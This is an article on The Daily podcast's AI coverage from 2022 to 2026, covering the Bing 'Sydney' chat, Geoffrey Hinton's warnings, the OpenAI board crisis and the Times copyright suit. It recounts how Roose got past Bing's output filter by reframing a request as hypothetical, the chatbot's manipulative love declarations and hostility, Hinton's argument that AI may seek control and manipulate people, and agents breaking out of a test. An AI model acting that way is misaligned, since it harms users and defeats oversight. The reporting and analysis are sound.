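# Artificial intelligence on The New York Times podcast The Daily, 2022 to 2026

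## The programme and its first chatbot episodes, December 2022 to February 2023

The Daily is the weekday news podcast of The New York Times. In a typical episode the host interviews one Times journalist about one story, asks the questions a newcomer to the subject would ask, and reads a few other headlines at the end. The podcast began in 2017 with Michael Barbaro, until then a political correspondent, as its host. Within a year it had over one million listeners a day, according to MPR News' *The Daily*. The most recent figure, "millions of listeners", comes from *The new co-hosts for The Daily*, the Times's April 2025 announcement by Dolnick, Szuchman and colleagues. Sabrina Tavernise joined Barbaro as co-host in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Natalie Kitroeff and Rachel Abrams Join 'The Daily' As Co-Hosts*. Rachel Abrams and Natalie Kitroeff, both Times reporters, replaced Tavernise as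 Barbaro's co-hosts on 3 June 2025.

Three Times journalists appear repeatedly in The Daily's episodes on AI. Kevin Roose is a technology columnist who also hosts the Times technology podcast Hard Fork with Casey Newton. Cade Metz reports on AI and the companies that build it. Kashmir Hill is a features writer who covers how technology, including chatbots, affects its users.

Most of what the episodes discuss depends on language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns these probabilities in training, when developers have it predict the next word across billions of sentences and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions.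 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, adds a second step. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) describes how human reviewers working from written guidelines "fine-tune" the model so that it behaves more like an assistant.

### ChatGPT reaches The Daily

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 16 December, Roose explained it on The Daily in a 33-minute episode, *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* (2022). According to the programme's notes, the chatbot could write essays, come up with scripts for television shows, answer mathematics questions and write code. *A Brief History of Podcasts Talking about A.I.* (McGinley Myers, 2026), which covers four years of such programmes, starts with this episode as The Daily's first demonstration of ChatGPT.

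Demonstrations suited the subject because few listeners had used a chatbot that could do any of this. Other broadcasters also gave demonstrations. In WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI*, from January 2023, a producer had ChatGPT write the introduction to a radio segment with Roose as the guest, and the presenter read it out.

The December episode was hopeful about the breadth of that list and about who could now use it. Its notes refer to "extraordinary powers" in the hands of anyone with internet access. Its title expressed a worry about capability, which was somewhat at odds with the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who that same month called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people against relying on it for anything important. Roose's main concern in this period was also modest. He later said he had thought factual errors were the biggest problem with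 these models, but two months after the episode he had changed his mind.

### Two Bing episodes in one week

Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, with a chat feature that ran on OpenAI's technology (Microsoft, 2023). Roose was among the journalists with early access, and at first he was delighted. A few weeks later, he told Next Big Idea Club that he had asked Bing to compare e-bikes and note which would fit into the trunk of his car, and it did, which no search engine had managed for him before. He wrote in the Times that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

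That was his published view when The Daily broadcast "The Online Search Wars", in which he assessed the new Bing, on Wednesday 15 February. The night before, after a Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, Roose had spent two hours talking to Bing's chat feature, and the conversation overturned his opinion. He returned to the programme later that week for *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*. "Something is not right," he told listeners, and he doubted that Microsoft had meant to build what he had encountered into a search engine. His column appeared on 16 February, and the chat made the front page of the printed paper the next day. On Sunday 19 February the podcast ran an hour-long Hard Fork episode in which, according to the notes to The Daily's *Sunday Special* (2023), Roose and Newton discussed why the tool seemed both more powerful and more unsettling than they had first believed.

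The Times published the whole conversation, some 10,000 words. Sean McGregor reproduced most of it, with commentary, in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023), a post on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. His post is the better place to follow the conversation, because the order of the messages matters a good deal for what came later.

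Roose opened by asking the chatbot for its name, its internal code name and its rules. He guessed the code name, Sydney, which had already leaked. He asked how the chatbot felt about its rules (good), whether it wished to change any (no), what ability it would like to have (seeing images) and what stressed it out (people who try to trick it). At about his fifteenth message, he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that a person represses, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot first replied that it had nothing to repress and was "just a chat mode", but then added that it might have a shadow self after all. Roose asked it to "tap into that feeling" and be "as unfiltered as possible". Its reply included the widely quoted lines "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive."

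He praised the answer and asked for more. A question about destructive acts produced a list that included hacking and propaganda, which vanished from the screen and left a stock refusal in its place. Roose asked again, this time as a pure hypothetical that would break no rules, and got his list. A further push brought up a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and that message vanished too. The chatbot's replies now turned hostile and called Roose "pushy and manipulative". He apologised, asked whether they could be friends, and moved to lighter questions about the staff at Microsoft and OpenAI. The chatbot supplied three colleagues named Alice, Bob and Carol, complete with anecdotes about failed cakes and office pranks. (Roose could not find them on the companies' websites.)

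About halfway through the conversation, Roose typed that he trusted and liked the chatbot. It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone. It replied that it wasn't Bing: "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." Roose then tried five times to change the subject. The chatbot returned to love after four of the attempts, including a question about films and another about programming languages. When he objected that he was happily married and had just had a lovely dinner with his wife, it replied that the dinner had been boring and that the couple did not love each other. The fifth attempt, a request for help with buying a garden rake, worked and got a dull but serviceable answer.

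Roose called this "one of the biggest changes of opinion I've had in my career". His two verdicts conflict less than that suggests, since they concern different uses of the product. He based the favourable one on short search queries and the second on two hours of open-ended conversation. Even on the bad night, the rake query went fine. In the column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023), he judged the chatbot "not ready for human contact". Factual errors had been his main worry, but he now worried more that such systems might learn to influence people and talk some of them into harmful acts. He added that Bing could write about its dark wishes but could not carry them out.

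### How a search engine comes to declare its love

The transcript can be explained without assuming that the chatbot had a mind with a secret. A language model continues the text it is given, and in a chat that text comes from several sources. Microsoft wrote the first part, a list of more than thirty instructions that users never saw, telling the model that it was Sydney, the chat mode of Bing, that it should be positive, interesting and engaging, and that it must not reveal its code name. Roose's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies followed, and the model produced each new reply as a continuation of all this text.

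McGregor compares this to improvised comedy, where performers accept a partner's premise and build on it. On this view, the instructions are just more text, and a strong enough cue later in the conversation can outweigh them. In a small experiment McGregor ran to show this, ChatGPT agreed never to write the phrase "two bits", but completed the jingle when McGregor typed "Shave and a haircut...". Similarly, the chatbot Roose spoke with had instructions to keep the name Sydney secret, but when he guessed it, the chatbot asked how he knew, as people tend to do when their secret has just come out.

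The shadow-self question worked in the same way on a larger scale. It called for the repressed wishes of a chatbot that lives under rules, which much science fiction describes. The first dark monologue then became part of the input for the next reply, making another dark reply more likely. The same loop probably explains the chatbot's repetitions. In the second hour, message after message ended with the same three questions, whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it, and each repetition gave the model another example of how its messages end.

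The deletions have a separate cause. As far as McGregor could infer from outside, a second program checked the output and deleted messages that triggered a safety rule. If the refusal then entered the conversation history, the model would have had to continue from that as well, which would help explain why the replies grew defensive for a while and became less so as Roose sent more messages.

McGregor overstates one point by saying that a chatbot always selects the most likely continuation. Developers usually have the software choose with some randomness among the likely ones, so another user typing Roose's exact words might have received different replies. Roose's own explanation to Next Big Idea Club was broadly correct ("word prediction machines"), though he conflated the model's parameters with the text it learns from.

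It is harder to say why the chatbot declared love in particular. Roose guessed that the source was novels in which an AI seduces a human. McGregor pointed to the many online conversations in which one person keeps declaring love and the other keeps deflecting. Both explanations are plausible, but neither man could test his guess.

Bing behaved much worse than ChatGPT, although both worked on the same principle and ChatGPT had millions of users asking it strange questions. The pseudonymous writer Gwern hypothesized at the time that Microsoft was running an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and had put it together in a hurry, without the training on human feedback that kept ChatGPT polite. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quoted the hypothesis at length in *AI #1*. Gwern was right about the model. Willison (2024), in *Open challenges for AI engineering*, and Roose both later wrote that Bing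 had been using an early version of GPT-4. The claim that Microsoft hurried and skipped that training remains an attractive conjecture.

### The complaint that Roose steered it

Many readers with some knowledge of the technology thought Roose had manufactured the story. Mike Solana made the case at greatest length in Pirate Wires, a technology newsletter, where he wrote that Roose was "making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself". Solana pointed out that the chatbot's replies closely followed the prompts. When Roose said it was unfair that Microsoft's staff hid their real names from the chatbot, the chatbot said so too. Solana also noted that the destructive acts on the list (fake news, offensive messages) were the things journalists fear from AI, and he accused Roose of never telling readers how the system worked. Mowshowitz took a similar view in an account headed "New York Times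 Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story".

Solana is plainly right about the mirroring, but his account of the mechanism is weaker. He describes the chatbot as repeatedly looking up stories about sinister AI and summarising them. Bing did search the web for the definition of Jung's term, as its reply mentions, but a language model can write a horror story without searching because the patterns are already in its parameters. His charge about explanation is only partly fair. He was writing about Roose's social media posts and the published transcript, but Roose's column does explain, near its end, that such models guess at a fitting answer from the text they learned from, and it states that Sydney is not sentient. Later critics have been even less careful. Defector described Roose as a man who thought that Bing had fallen in love with him, which Roose had expressly denied.

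Roose openly acknowledged steering the conversation. He wrote in his column that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" to test its limits, and that most people would use it for homework and shopping. He told The Ringer that he had seen other users' screenshots and wanted to see for himself how far it would go. After the story broke, he asked AI experts about the exchange. Some gave the reassuring answer that he should have expected such a response because he had asked the chatbot about its shadow self. But he was uneasy that Microsoft could not tell him why it had happened.

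The transcript shows that Roose and the chatbot both shaped the conversation. Roose asked for the shadow self repeatedly and with some skill, so that half of the conversation is weak evidence of anything except that the model would play along. He did not ask for a declaration of love. His column says it came "out of nowhere", which isn't quite right, because he had just professed trust and asked for a secret. He also helped bring about the ending. After the exchange about a rake, the chatbot asked whether he wanted to talk about something else, and he answered "no, but i get the feeling you do". Still, a search engine that returns to the subject after four requests to drop it has a fault, whoever started the conversation.

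Better evidence comes from users who did not steer the chatbot. One user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing. Bing insisted that the year was still 2022, told the user "You have not been a good user", and demanded an apology. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) includes a timeline that lists several reports of strange or threatening behaviour from the days before Roose's column. It also lists a forum post that is much more awkward for Microsoft. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained that a chatbot called "Sidney", a preview of the same product, was misbehaving.

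The critics had a point about Roose's prompts, but the product was faulty regardless. Their best evidence came from the full transcript published by the Times, without which no one could have seen how the prompts worked. Mowshowitz gave the paper credit for publishing it. The Associated Press described a conversation in which Bing compared its reporter to Hitler, but did not publish the full exchange.

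### What Microsoft changed

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose before publication that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The forum post from India suggests that someone could have discovered them in the preview. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of user ratings of Bing's answers were positive. It attributed the remaining problems to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Both explanations fit the Roose transcript well but the *Avatar* exchange less well. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous of Microsoft to treat the failures as just a matter of tone.

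In response, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five exchanges per session and fifty per day. Users who reached the session limit had to clear the conversation and start again. The company estimated that only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty messages or more. Under the cap, Roose's session would have ended long before he brought up Jung. The cap limited the length of conversations without changing the model. Within days, Roose noticed that Bing also refused to discuss its feelings, rules or programming.

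Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges per session and added a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. In March it raised the limits to ten exchanges per session and 120 a day, Windows Central reported in *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*.

The effect on the rest of the industry is harder to measure, and the main source is Roose. A year later, he wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality, and that engineers at one of them had made "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" a priority for a coming release. He thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, but he regretted the scale of the backlash, which he believed had left the public with safe but very boring chatbots.

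### What newer chatbots made of Roose

The episode also affected later chatbots, because articles about Sydney spread across the web, where developers get their training data. In August 2024, Roose reported in the Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* that newer chatbots from several companies were oddly hostile when people asked about him. Meta's Llama 3 produced a tirade that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". His explanation, in a passage excerpted by Longreads, was that the systems had learned to connect his name with the demise of a well-known chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat".

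The first half of that explanation is reasonable. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that text a model memorises from the internet is "memorialized" in it. The second half goes beyond the evidence. Bjarnason, a web developer and critic of the AI industry, objected that when a model of the internet's text produces "I hate Kevin Roose", this shows only that the phrase is a likely continuation of his name, and that no system need regard him as a threat to produce it. Even the first half rests on a handful of exchanges. To test it properly, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the Sydney articles and once without, and ask both versions the same questions about Roose.

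## Hinton's warning and the OpenAI board crisis, May to November 2023

Three months after the Bing episodes, The Daily turned from the faults of one product to the dangers of the technology in general. On 30 May 2023 it released *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023), a 39-minute episode built on Cade Metz's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had just left Google. In the episode's notes, the producers called his warning one of the "sharpest and most urgent" in the debate. Metz had reported the resignation on 1 May in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023), after a long conversation in Hinton's dining room in Toronto.

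Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. These strengths make up most of a language model's parameters. During training, back-propagation, a procedure Hinton helped to develop, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. The software then adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise flowers, dogs and cars in photographs. Google paid $44 million for their company. Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2018, and won the Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

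Hinton told Metz that he had resigned to speak freely about the risks, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it. On the day the article appeared, he wrote on Twitter that it wrongly implied he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also gave his age, 75, as part of the reason for leaving.

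### What changed his mind

Hinton had long assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain. He began to doubt this in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained language models on much more text. One shock was that Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

He also argued that back-propagation may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A language model has far fewer connections than a human brain, yet by his estimate it knows a thousand times as much as a person. The comparison is a little unfair to the brain, because a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and some of its advantage in knowledge must come from that extra text.

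His argument about copying is stronger. If each of a thousand identical copies of a model is trained on different texts, developers can combine the resulting parameter changes and load them into every copy, so that each has what all thousand learned. People have to pass knowledge on in sentences, and Hinton described teaching someone quantum mechanics that way as "a long, painful process". He summarized the difference as "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", which is true of training but not of ordinary use. The chatbots available in 2023 did not change their parameters during a conversation, so the other copies learned nothing from a user's chat unless the company later trained on it.

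Because of these arguments, he came to expect machines smarter than people sooner. He told Metz he had once thought they were thirty to fifty years away or more. By May 2023 he was saying "maybe twenty years, maybe five", according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*.

### The dangers he named

Some of the dangers Hinton described required only the technology of 2023 and people willing to misuse it. He expected false pictures, videos and text to fill the internet until ordinary people could no longer tell what was true, and he worried that people would train chatbots to sway elections. He thought AI would take over routine office work and possibly much more. He had long been concerned about military uses of AI. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he did not want Pentagon funding, and he now predicted that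 Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build robots to kill Ukrainians. As a first step, he proposed an international agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*.

Loss of control is a separate danger, and it could arise without anyone intending harm. Hinton set out the reasoning at a conference at MIT two days after Metz's article. He began with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what people want. Eventually, he said, someone will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal that a person has given them. Some versions of ChatGPT could already do this. He argued that getting more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose, because it makes other goals easier to reach, and that a capable system would work this out. In his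 view, keeping such a system away from machinery and weapons would not be enough, because a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be very good at manipulating people into operating them for it.

More than 27,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton had not signed it, and he called the idea of a halt naive because companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China. His one hopeful point was that rivals have a reason to cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for everyone.

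News reports often treated the two kinds of danger as one. On NPR, two days before The Daily's episode, Allyn (2023) played a clip of Hinton warning that machines smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control", then told listeners that Hinton mainly meant disinformation campaigns. Hinton did worry about disinformation, but in the clip he was talking about machines taking control. The difference matters for policy, because better labelling of fake images would do nothing about a system that seeks control.

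### The objection that machines do not want power

O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the field's founding scientists disagreed about its dangers and how to prevent them. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejected the loss-of-control argument. He told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over was a projection of human nature onto machines. In his view, evolution gave people the drive to dominate, but intelligence alone would not give that drive to a machine, whose objectives come from engineers.

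Hinton's argument about subgoals deals with LeCun's point about motive. Hinton agreed that AI systems lack people's built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive. But he argued that a system can seek control without wanting it for its own sake, just as a person who does not care about money may still need some to travel. This does not show that engineers would fail to notice or rule out such a subgoal. On that question, Hinton offered little more than the remark that "smart things can outsmart us". A chatbot that answers one message at a time could not settle the matter either way. The AI agents that broke out of a test in 2026, which The Daily also covered, are closer to the case he had in mind.

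Other critics thought talk of extinction distracted from harms already under way. The best known was Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Hinton told CNN that these concerns were less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. That ranking is reasonable if his forecast is right, but it doesn't justify neglecting the smaller problems.

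Hinton was open about how little he knew. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. He told The Spectator that when there are two possibilities and you have very little understanding of what's going on, you should say 50 percent. This is a way of expressing ignorance, and the figure depends on how one counts the possibilities (with three, each gets a third). By June 2025 the notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* gave a 20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction. The difference between the two numbers is not evidence that the risk had fallen.

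### Hinton's position in 2025 and 2026

Hinton has since become more alarmed. He believes that AI may already be conscious, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025). In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November he told the Guardian that humanity might turn out to have been better off without the technology. He also warned of a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, Booth (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. Speaking to Channel 4 News, he compared the coming disaster to Chernobyl, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

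Hinton's blackout forecast has a date, unlike most of what he said in 2023, but his record with dates is poor. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals went on hiring them. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in autumn 2026. If criminals used AI tools to cause a blackout, it would support Hinton's warnings about misuse. It would support his argument about control only if an AI system caused it against its operators' wishes.

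### Who controlled OpenAI

On the day The Daily broadcast the Hinton episode, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and the company's chief scientist. Less than six months later, Sutskever told Altman that OpenAI's board was firing him.

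The board could do this because it ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the history from *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed about 260 people for the book, including over ninety current or former OpenAI staff and executives. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work) benefits all of humanity. Training models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control and capped the returns that investors could earn from it.

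OpenAI's investors could not replace its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to the mission even if investors lost money. In November 2023 there were six directors, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. The six were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three people who did not work at the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

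The board did not have the money or the computers, which came mostly from Microsoft. Altman began courting Microsoft in 2018. In Hao's account, Bill Gates was not impressed by OpenAI's game-playing programs or its robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. The closest thing OpenAI had was GPT-2, an early language model, so the researchers set out to train a larger one to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Some members of a team under Dario Amodei, who later left to found Anthropic, came to believe that the deal gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. Some people at OpenAI therefore doubted Altman's candour at least four years before the board acted.

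### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to a Formula One race, when he joined a video call with the board. Sutskever told him that he was out and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help. The directors wrote in the announcement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but did not explain what he had been less than candid about. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that day.

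Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and Murati took his side. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

With this offer available, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter on Monday threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

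The board kept its legal authority throughout, but a company with no staff and no computers would have been of little use to the mission. The letter is weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman, because many held shares they were about to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis had put the sale in doubt. Some probably signed out of loyalty, and others to protect their savings or because everyone around them was signing.

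### Optimists and pessimists

The Daily broadcast "Inside the Coup at OpenAI" on Wednesday 22 November, hours after the announcement of Altman's return, with Michael Barbaro as host and Metz as guest. The episode mainly presented the crisis as a clash between optimists such as Altman, who wanted to build AI quickly and put it in people's hands, and pessimists on the board, who feared what it might do. Metz also told Barbaro that nobody knew why the board had acted.

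"Coup" was a loaded word for a board using a power it plainly had. At a company meeting on the first day, at least two OpenAI employees had asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a coup or a "hostile takeover", and he said it was not, according to reporting by The Information that Tsai (2023) collected.

Other journalists had interpreted the firing in a similar way to Metz. The Information reported that employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. In The Atlantic, Hao and Charlie Warzel described deep disagreements over the speed of commercial releases, and Willison (2023) thought their article "strongly supports" the view that these had led to the dismissal. The reports established that people at OpenAI disagreed about safety before the board fired Altman, but not that the board fired him for that reason. The directors had given a different one.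 Two days before the broadcast, Shear wrote publicly that he had asked about the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

The Daily then rebroadcast *An Interview With Sam Altman*, which Kevin Roose and Casey Newton had recorded for Hard Fork two days before the dismissal. The producers presented it as a way to understand how Altman had become controversial inside his own company, because he described his "worldview" in it. This kept attention on his opinions about AI, although the board had complained about his honesty.

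### What later evidence shows about the dismissal

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary the company published in March 2024, the old board dismissed him because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This counts against The Daily's interpretation, though less strongly because the people who commissioned the review were running OpenAI alongside Altman and did not publish the full report.

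On a podcast that May, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman replied that he disagreed significantly with her recollection.

Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. He discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors before Altman's dismissal, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He also acknowledged that much of the memo's material had come from Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

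The clearest example is Murati's testimony, which the court heard in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Musk owns another, so none of them is neutral, but their accounts agree with Toner's on the central complaint. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also examined Altman's truthfulness in a 16,000-word New Yorker investigation, which they discussed with a legal scholar in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

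On this evidence, the board fired Altman mainly because its members had stopped believing what he told them. Safety was still relevant, because some of the disputed statements were about safety procedures. A board responsible for ensuring that AI benefits humanity relies on its chief executive for accurate information about risk, and directors who take the dangers seriously will mind more about being misled. The Daily described the fears in the background of the decision and probably mistook them for its cause. Metz's admission that nobody knew the reason has held up better than that explanation.

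Murati is especially hard to place in either camp. She had taken complaints about Altman's management to the board, then helped to bring him back. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. In June 2026 Murati told a Bloomberg conference that she had helped Altman return because OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him.

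## Training data and the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

On 27 December 2023, five weeks after The Daily covered Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Hard Fork discussed the suit in January 2024. The Daily appears never to have devoted an episode to it, but the suit came up in an April 2024 episode about where AI companies get their training data.

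The Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles without permission to train their models, and of using those models to compete with the paper as a source of information. The complaint included examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages almost word for word. The Times also objected to chatbots that repeated product recommendations from Wirecutter, its review site, without the links that earn the site a commission. It estimated the damages in the billions of dollars, without naming an exact sum, and asked the court to order the destruction of models and datasets containing its work.

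OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company learned of the suit by reading the Times, after what it considered good-faith talks. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that its training was covered by fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. It also accused the Times of manipulating prompts to force the chatbot into copying. Microsoft compared the suit to Hollywood's campaign against the video recorder. The accusation about prompts is relevant to how often ordinary users see copied articles, but it does not answer the claim about training, because any copying for training happened before a user typed anything.

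### "A.I.'s Original Sin"

The Daily broadcast "A.I.'s Original Sin" on 16 April 2024. Michael Barbaro interviewed Cade Metz about an investigation that Metz and four colleagues had published ten days earlier. Language models improve with more text, but by late 2021 OpenAI had used up most of the good English text it could find online. It therefore built Whisper, a speech-to-text program, and used it to transcribe at least a million hours of YouTube video. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the transcripts, although YouTube's rules restrict this kind of use.

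Google owns YouTube and had an obvious reason to object, but some of its employees knew what OpenAI was doing and did nothing. Metz said Google had used YouTube transcripts to train its own models, so a complaint might have drawn attention to its own conduct. At Meta, managers and lawyers discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster for its books. They also talked about taking copyrighted material from the internet and accepting the risk of lawsuits.

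Google replied that it had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices and that it prohibited unauthorised scraping of YouTube. It acknowledged training on some YouTube content, which it said its agreements with creators allowed. OpenAI said it curated a unique dataset for each model. Meta pointed to its investments in AI and to the billions of images and videos shared publicly on Instagram and Facebook. Only Google disputed anything in the report, and a company can truthfully say it had no official knowledge of something that several employees knew. The evidence on Meta was the firmest because the Times had recordings of the meetings, while the YouTube findings relied on unnamed sources.

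### Fair use on the programme and in court

Barbaro and Metz explained fair use as a matter of weighing transformation against competition. The AI companies say they transform what they copy, because a model learns from an article and then produces something new. Publishers and authors say the new product competes with the original. US law also requires judges to consider the nature of the copied work and how much of it was copied. Leaving these factors out was a fair simplification, since the AI cases so far have depended mostly on transformation and competition.

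News raises another difficulty because copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts reported. If someone asks ChatGPT who won an election instead of opening the Times, the paper loses a visit but, in OpenAI's view, nothing that copyright protects.

Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had presented so little evidence of harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises Chhabria's position as "usually not fair use". The case also showed that Meta had downloaded pirated books after its talks about acquiring books.

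Chhabria's main concern was market dilution, in which a model fills a market with competing works, even if none of them copies an existing one. He thought news might be more exposed to this than some other kinds of writing. The Times and its fellow plaintiffs now rely on that remark, which he made in a case that Meta won.

By February 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. The first appeals court to rule on AI training then decided against the AI company, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it and drew many of the memos' questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judgment.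 Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held on 29 September that this use of the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used them for a highly similar purpose.

Ross's search engine showed its users passages from judges' opinions and never the headnotes. The ruling is therefore awkward for OpenAI, which relies heavily on the argument that ChatGPT seldom repeats an article. But Ross made one product for one market and its software did not generate text, whereas people use ChatGPT for far more than news. The two sides' allies disagreed about the decision. Madigan (2026) took the rights holders' view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the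 decision a disservice to fair use.

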